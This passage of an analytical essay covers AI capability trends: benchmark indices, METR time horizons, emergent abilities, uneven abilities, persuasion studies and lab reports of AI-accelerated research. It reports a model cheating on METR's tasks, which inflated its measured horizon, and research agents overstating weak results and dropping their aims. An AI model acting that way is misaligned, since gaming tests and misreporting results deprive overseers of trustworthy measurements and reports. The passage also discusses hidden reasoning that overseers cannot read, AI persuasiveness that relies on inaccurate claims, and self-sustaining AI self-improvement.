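| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The largest step, 6.6 points, came with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this training have gained about 6 points a year, so the step equalled about 13 months of their progress. It came less than three months after the previous record, which makes it a discontinuity of a little over ten months by AI Impacts' method. Measured against the slower rise in the record between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the discontinuity was about two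 years, still far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial one. The size of the step is uncertain, since Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138.

Progress has been faster since reasoning models arrived, with the record rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. One Epoch AI analysis dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that growth became 90 per cent faster. It also estimates that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent that October. The speed-up may not be general. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the change.

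Of the advances in this record, reasoning models come closest to the missing piece that some people expected to cause a jump. This one idea improved scores on many tests and sped up progress, but it didn't give OpenAI a long lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that scored 139.7 in January 2025, four months after o1-mini. In February, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed o1-mini's score without using the new method. The idea's quick spread fits Hanson's expectation that innovations would leak or be traded, but it mattered more than he expected any single innovation to.

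The index doesn't mark a human level, and both of its fixed points are AI models, so it can't show when models entered or left the human range. A high score doesn't establish human-level ability either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

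### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), compares models with people. Researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

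Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 10 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is two hours, but its 80 per cent horizon is only about half an hour. Neither figure is the time the model spends working, since it might finish a two-hour task in five minutes or fail it in one.

| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
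| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March METR corrected its curve-fitting, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent cut equals less than six weeks of progress, so the correction hardly changes the overall trend.

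Forecasters have been wrong about this series in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been reasonably good arguments that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached less than half that, and he saw no very large jumps. A few months later, progress was faster than expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made when Claude Opus 4.5 still held the record. It gave a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

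Estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend starts and which tasks METR uses.

| Period and source | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, METR's original tasks | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2025 alone, Greenblatt | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Since 2023, METR's revised tasks | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, METR's revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

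METR (2026) didn't remeasure models from before 2023 when it revised its tasks, so the new set can't confirm the old long-run trend. METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year but mentions that some METR staff suspect measurement noise in the latest figures. A doubling time of about four months seems a fair reading of the recent data. The UK's AI Security Institute got 4.2 months for the 80 per cent horizon.

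The index implies a similar rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. Both measures lean towards programming and other work that a computer can check, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

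METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks used for these figures. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so one or two extra successes can change a strong model's result considerably. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and estimated how long the others take. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, the top of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate.

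Cheating can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Plotting only the highest would show an enormous jump, while plotting only the lowest would show a small decline from Claude Opus 4.6.

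The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

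The estimated doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Those tasks would then seem shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

METR has since added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended than the earlier ones. Some abilities still improved exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none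 of the designs useful.

Success rates on real work also rose over 2026 without an obvious leap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's coding agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work as they improved.

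### Tests that models passed within months

Progress looks much more sudden on some individual tests. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60 per cent. The best language model scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and another reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026.

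Models took at most nine months to go from 3 per cent to above the human average of 60 per cent. They gained 81.6 points in that time, or about 9 a month. At a constant pace, they would have gained the 57 points needed to reach the human average in a little over six months. Chess programs took up to 27 years to go from a beginner's rating to one above the average player's.

The comparison with chess is a little unfair. Most people can solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without training, so the test may be more like the ImageNet photograph test, which programs also mastered quickly, than like a game that takes years to learn. The Foundation also chose puzzles that existing AI did poorly on. Scores on a test designed this way start near zero however capable the models are at other things, and the test gives developers an obvious target.

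ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best model at its release scored 0.50 per cent, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. These scores come from a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent, also on 3 September, with a different harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher score and adds that the model was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The gap between Astra's two scores is larger than the gain from July to September, but only the standard scores show how much the models themselves improved.

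Models improved at mathematics nearly as fast. The problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath are meant to be hard even for specialists. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on them in early 2026, and its successor Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent by the summer. In between, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75 per cent, so the rise looks more abrupt in a chart of one company's models than in a chart of the whole field.

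The index can rise steadily even when scores on individual tests climb quickly, because it averages over many such climbs that begin at different dates. In Epoch's formula, a model's expected score on a test rises from 10 to 90 per cent as its ability rises by 4.4 ÷ *a* points, where *a* is the test's steepness. If *a* is 0.2, the model must gain 22 points, which takes about 19 months at 14 points a year. If *a* is 0.5, the rise takes under eight months. ARC-AGI-2 would need a steepness of about 0.5 to fit, which isn't extreme.

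Another of Astra's results fits a steady trend less well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The answer is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra solved so much of the test. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade, so Astra was more than three years early. That is a larger discontinuity than any in the index, although it is measured against a forecast and is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The result also matters for safety, because people can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

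### The dispute over emergent abilities

Sudden gains on single tests were already controversial when language models were much weaker. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but small ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and those with 13 billion or more did far better.

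Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump in ability. A sum with one wrong digit scores zero if only an exact answer counts. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

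Long tasks can create the same effect because one mistake may ruin the result, just as a small fault may ruin an emulation. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and each new model is about five percentage points more likely than the last to get any given step right.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
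| 99% | 82% |

Marking each step shows steady progress throughout, while checking only finished work shows almost nothing from the first three models and then a rapid rise. Both measurements are accurate, but an employer who needs finished work will care more about the right-hand column. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that many jumps were predictable with a better measure, but the jumps in usefulness were still real.

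Later work supports parts of both positions, suggesting that some jumps may be real but that researchers can sometimes predict them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models scored no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even with smoother scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) used small models given extra training on a task to predict when larger models would be able to do it without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

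These studies mostly compare models of different sizes, which a developer could train in the same month. An ability that appears suddenly as models get larger will appear suddenly over time only if developers move to the larger size quickly.

Even when language models gain abilities suddenly, they gain different abilities at different times. They could write passable emails long before they could do research-level mathematics. A faithful brain emulation, by contrast, would gain most of its donor's abilities together.

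### How much outsiders can see

Whether a step counts as small depends partly on the units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a gain of two index points might be trivial at one level and transformative at another. This weakens any claim that language models have improved in equal steps, or that their underlying progress is exponential. Claims about the order of the models are safer. Between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, each record-holder beat the last by a modest amount on tests that also separated weaker models, and people could use most of the intermediate versions.

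Recent progress may be faster than the public record suggests. In a November 2026 report quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate covers only one company, and Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the leaders. The change looks smaller at OpenAI. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch's figure of 14.

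METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, three of which it finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out and show that the rate itself has risen.

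If a developer gains 14 points a year and releases a model every three months, each release will be about 3.5 points better than the last. If it kept its models private for a year, the next release would be 14 points better, more than twice the largest step so far.

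## What "human level" means for a system with uneven abilities

A combined score like Epoch's averages over tests that models pass at very different times. In 2026 one team found AI more persuasive in written conversation than champion debaters, while another found that AI couldn't turn an open research question into a publishable paper. Nobody can name the day such a system reaches human level, because the answer depends on which abilities count, how much each counts, and which people set the standard.

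An emulation mostly avoids this difficulty. A faithful copy of an accountant would have all her abilities, weaknesses and memories at once, including her skill with figures and her poor French. Even if she were a beginner at chess, she and her copy would both count as human level.

### Which people, and which abilities

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early attempt to define levels for uneven systems. Their scheme, Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), compares a system's performance on each task with that of adults who have the relevant skill. A competent system matches at least the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, an exceptional one the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. Below these is an "emerging" level, for systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

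Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT and its rivals competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them emerging overall. They didn't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but expected it to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

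Google DeepMind's later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), compares systems with a different group of people, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It proposes testing ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition, to see where a system would rank in that sample. One profile it describes is a system that scores above the median in all ten.

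Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. An emulation of a randomly chosen adult would probably not meet the standard.

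### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten components, based on a psychological theory of human abilities, and measures them with tests adapted from those designed for people. Each component is worth ten points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

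| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases, and at that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But both scores for storing memories (continuing to learn from new experience) were zero, so a straight line through them would stay at zero.

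Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets great strength in one component hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with a total that adds the parts together.

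The scores also don't measure ability far above human level. GPT-5 gets ten points for mathematics, and a system better than every living mathematician would get the same ten. The profiles are out of date too, because later models are much better at mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

### One system with four possible dates

Suppose an AI has three abilities, each scored so that 100 is human level. Writing starts at 70 and gains 20 points a year, mathematics starts at 40 and gains 20, and memory starts at 10 and gains 10. These numbers are invented.

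| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 70 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 250 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Memory | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 73 | 90 | 107 | 190 |
| Average, counting nothing above 100 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 83 | 100 |

The strongest ability passes human level during year 2. Most abilities (two out of three) have reached it by year 3, and the average passes it in year 4. The weakest ability reaches it only in year 9. If scores above 100 count as 100, as in the Hendrycks total, the average also reaches human level only in year 9, because scores above 100 can no longer offset scores below it.

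An emulation of someone who scores 110, 80 and 100 would have all three scores as soon as it ran. People could still argue about whether 80 in mathematics was good enough, but that argument would apply just as much to the person who was copied.

### Persuasion

The clearest recent case of AI passing the top of the human range is in persuasion. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

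The contest was designed to be hard for the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
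|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human range on this task is narrow. Elite debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than random online workers, and the AI led the debaters by more than that. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, on a slightly different calculation.

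Much of the lead came from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An emulated debater running much faster than a person might gain some of the same advantage if it knew enough facts. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as closely as accurate ones.

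The AI also did better when real money was at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The effects on donations and opinions mostly faded. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was undetectable.

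This is strong evidence about written conversations between strangers who volunteered for a study, but weaker evidence about persuasion in general, because friends, experienced politicians or people speaking face to face might do better than the debaters did.

### Research

AI did much worse in a test of open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through many steps on a computer. This one ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

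They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had completed all the engineering without human help and had proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. When automated reviews found serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

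Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, so the first agent's setup probably wasn't the cause. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Agents also beat experts at some tasks in the same field, including speeding up the training of a small language model. A program can score that work immediately, which nobody can yet do for the choice of a worthwhile experiment. Even "AI research" is therefore too broad a category to have a single date for reaching human level.

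### Success half the time, or four times in five

The date can also depend on how much reliability a user needs. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, a nearly 11-fold difference. If horizons double every four months, the 80 per cent horizon will take about 14 months to reach the current 50 per cent horizon. Two employers who need different levels of reliability could therefore disagree by more than a year about when AI became able to do a five-hour task.

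The gap is usually smaller than this. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) calculates that the 80 per cent horizon has been about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon for leading models since GPT-4. The ratio hardly changed as the horizons grew from minutes to hours.

A large gap between a system's 50 and 80 per cent horizons doesn't itself put it below human level, because the gap for people is even larger. People's 80 per cent horizon is about a twenty-fifth of their 50 per cent horizon. They fail some short tasks, but their chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, perhaps because they notice mistakes and recover from them.

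If a person and an AI each completed half of all ten-hour tasks, and their success rates followed a standard statistical curve (a Weibull curve) that fits these ratios, they would perform equally only on tasks of that length. The person would complete about 21 per cent of 100-hour tasks and the AI about 3 per cent, but the AI would do better than the person on half-hour tasks.

Partial success raises a similar problem. *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of computer use, contains 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that most tasks involve at least two programs or services and that agents need more than 250 steps on average. The test records both partial and full completion, and AI could reach human level on partial completion well before it does on full completion.

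Tests of separate faculties can't settle whether a system is ready for a job. Burnell and colleagues say developers also need to test it on complete pieces of real work. One example they cite is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which measures how far AI can automate remote work.

### More warning, but a less familiar danger

Because AI gains different abilities at different times, society can respond to them one at a time. Election officials can prepare for AI that out-argues campaigners while research laboratories still depend on human judgement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, suggests that if progress keeps accelerating, AI may bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single step at human level. A faithful emulation would be more sudden, because it would have all the abilities of the person it copied from the start.

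But a dangerous ability can pass human level while the system as a whole still looks unimpressive. Suppose writing in the invented example becomes dangerous at a score of 150. The AI gets there in year 4, when its capped average is only 83 and its memory is half as good as a person's. A government that waited for the capped average to reach 100 would act five years late.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, therefore advises governments to watch for particular abilities instead of waiting for AGI. It names sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The order in which abilities arrive matters too. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning.

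Experience with people is a poor guide to a system with uneven abilities, because a person who can do a difficult task can usually do easier related ones. Mineault and colleagues asked leading models from late 2025 to build an app for practising simple chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, with pieces that a user could drag, but they often filled the app with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have checked that the app served its purpose.

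*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that users often can't see where the weak spots are. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. An official might make the opposite mistake, watching an AI fail at a child's puzzle and assuming that it couldn't plan a cyberattack, which would be a reasonable inference about a person.

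An emulation would keep the familiar human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, at least until somebody modified it. This supports the first of the three benefits Bostrom considered, but not the one about speed.

### A late jump

After years of uneven progress, AI could still suddenly reach human level in its last weak ability. Suppose that in year 5 of the invented example, a new method raises memory from 60 to 100. Writing is then at 170 and mathematics at 140, so the first system without a weakness is already far above people at everything else. Without the new method, memory reaches 100 more slowly, in year 9, when writing is at 250 and mathematics at 220. Eth's suggestion that the first human-level AI might be far more capable than the smartest people could therefore prove correct without a jump in any single ability.

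AI's usefulness might rise especially fast as it nears being able to do a whole job. If AI instantly does 90 per cent of a job and a person does the rest, that person can do ten times as much work. At 99 per cent, the person can do 100 times as much. Once AI can do the last 1 per cent, the supply of people no longer limits the work.

AI systems have improved quickly in some of their weak areas. In the Hendrycks profile, GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for reasoning about new problems, and GPT-5, released less than two and a half years later, scored seven. Morris and colleagues also note that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level sooner.

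The main reply is that today's AI has several separate weaknesses, which developers will probably fix at different times. Mineault and colleagues list weaknesses including poor self-monitoring, inflexibility, weak common sense and difficulty understanding other people. They blame a shortage of training data about how people think. They say the large collections of brain and behaviour data needed to fix this don't yet exist, and gathering them would take time.

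Developers also find partial substitutes for a missing ability before they can build the ability itself. They already make up for missing long-term memory by giving models huge amounts of text to work from or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that these workarounds can hide how limited a system is, and that they fail on work that builds up over weeks. But users already get some of the benefits of memory this way, so real memory would add less than the models' score of zero on it suggests.

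This reply is convincing for most of the weaknesses but less so for learning. An AI that learned from experience could use that ability to correct its other faults, and it would already be above human level in many fields when it started. The change would be more gradual if the first such systems learned slowly or unreliably for several years. A faithful emulation would inherit its donor's ability to learn, but a slightly faulty one seems especially likely to lose it, so lasting memory could be among the last abilities to arrive by either route.

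## How fast AI may move once it is above human level

An AI with uneven abilities can start to speed up AI research long before it matches people at everything, because it is good at programming. How fast it improves then depends on whether the added effort outweighs the growing difficulty of improvement, the two parts of Bostrom's ratio. We can't infer this from how long the AI took to cross the human range.

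### When progress feeds on itself

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of hardware. Whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. But they find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling may take more work. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, with twice as many researchers to do it:

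time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, meaning each doubling of research more than doubles software efficiency. The table gives two invented cases, one with *r* above 1 and one with *r* below 1. In both, the first doubling takes six months.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed, compared with the last doubling | 4 times | 1.4 times |
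| Second doubling | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 3 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 511 years | 20 months |

If *r* stayed at 2, efficiency would become infinite before the end of the 21st month, so *r* must eventually fall, and the important question is how far AI gets before then.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the case above the threshold a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI would keep improving faster and faster even if nobody added people or computing power. They point out that fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, although I. J. Good thought it would. The left-hand column of the table shows cases where machines do all the work and progress still fizzles out.

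Progress can also speed up only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the easy ones first. Fast progress at the start might be a poor guide to how quickly anyone can make the harder improvements.

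### Reports from inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of tasks, but completing none autonomously.

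AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. In August Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

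Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff then made their own assessment, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of it.

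The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cites the report's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

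Anthropic staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a programmer who works faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). By his account, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions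 to training on its own, but that progress could speed up further.

According to Naam, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the change, though their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed. They also found that each further unit of progress takes more inputs than the last. If so, Anthropic could be moving twice as fast and still be below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

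Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI still needs a lot of human help. Naam read OpenAI's chart of its own research tasks as showing an 80 per cent time horizon of roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. Even on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention only 86 per cent of the time. After OpenAI published newer data in November, he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and put the horizon at 16 minutes. Google's was about nine minutes. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

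The 80 per cent horizon makes progress look slower than some other measures. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, twice the share in March. Their 50 per cent horizon was therefore probably around two hours, seven or eight times the 80 per cent horizon. An agent that fails half the time is still useful to a researcher who can spot the failures and try again. It would be much less useful in a laboratory without people, where one undetected error could spoil months of work. Naam's figure is a good reason to doubt that AI could run the whole research process today, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is speeding up human researchers.

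### Models of the feedback

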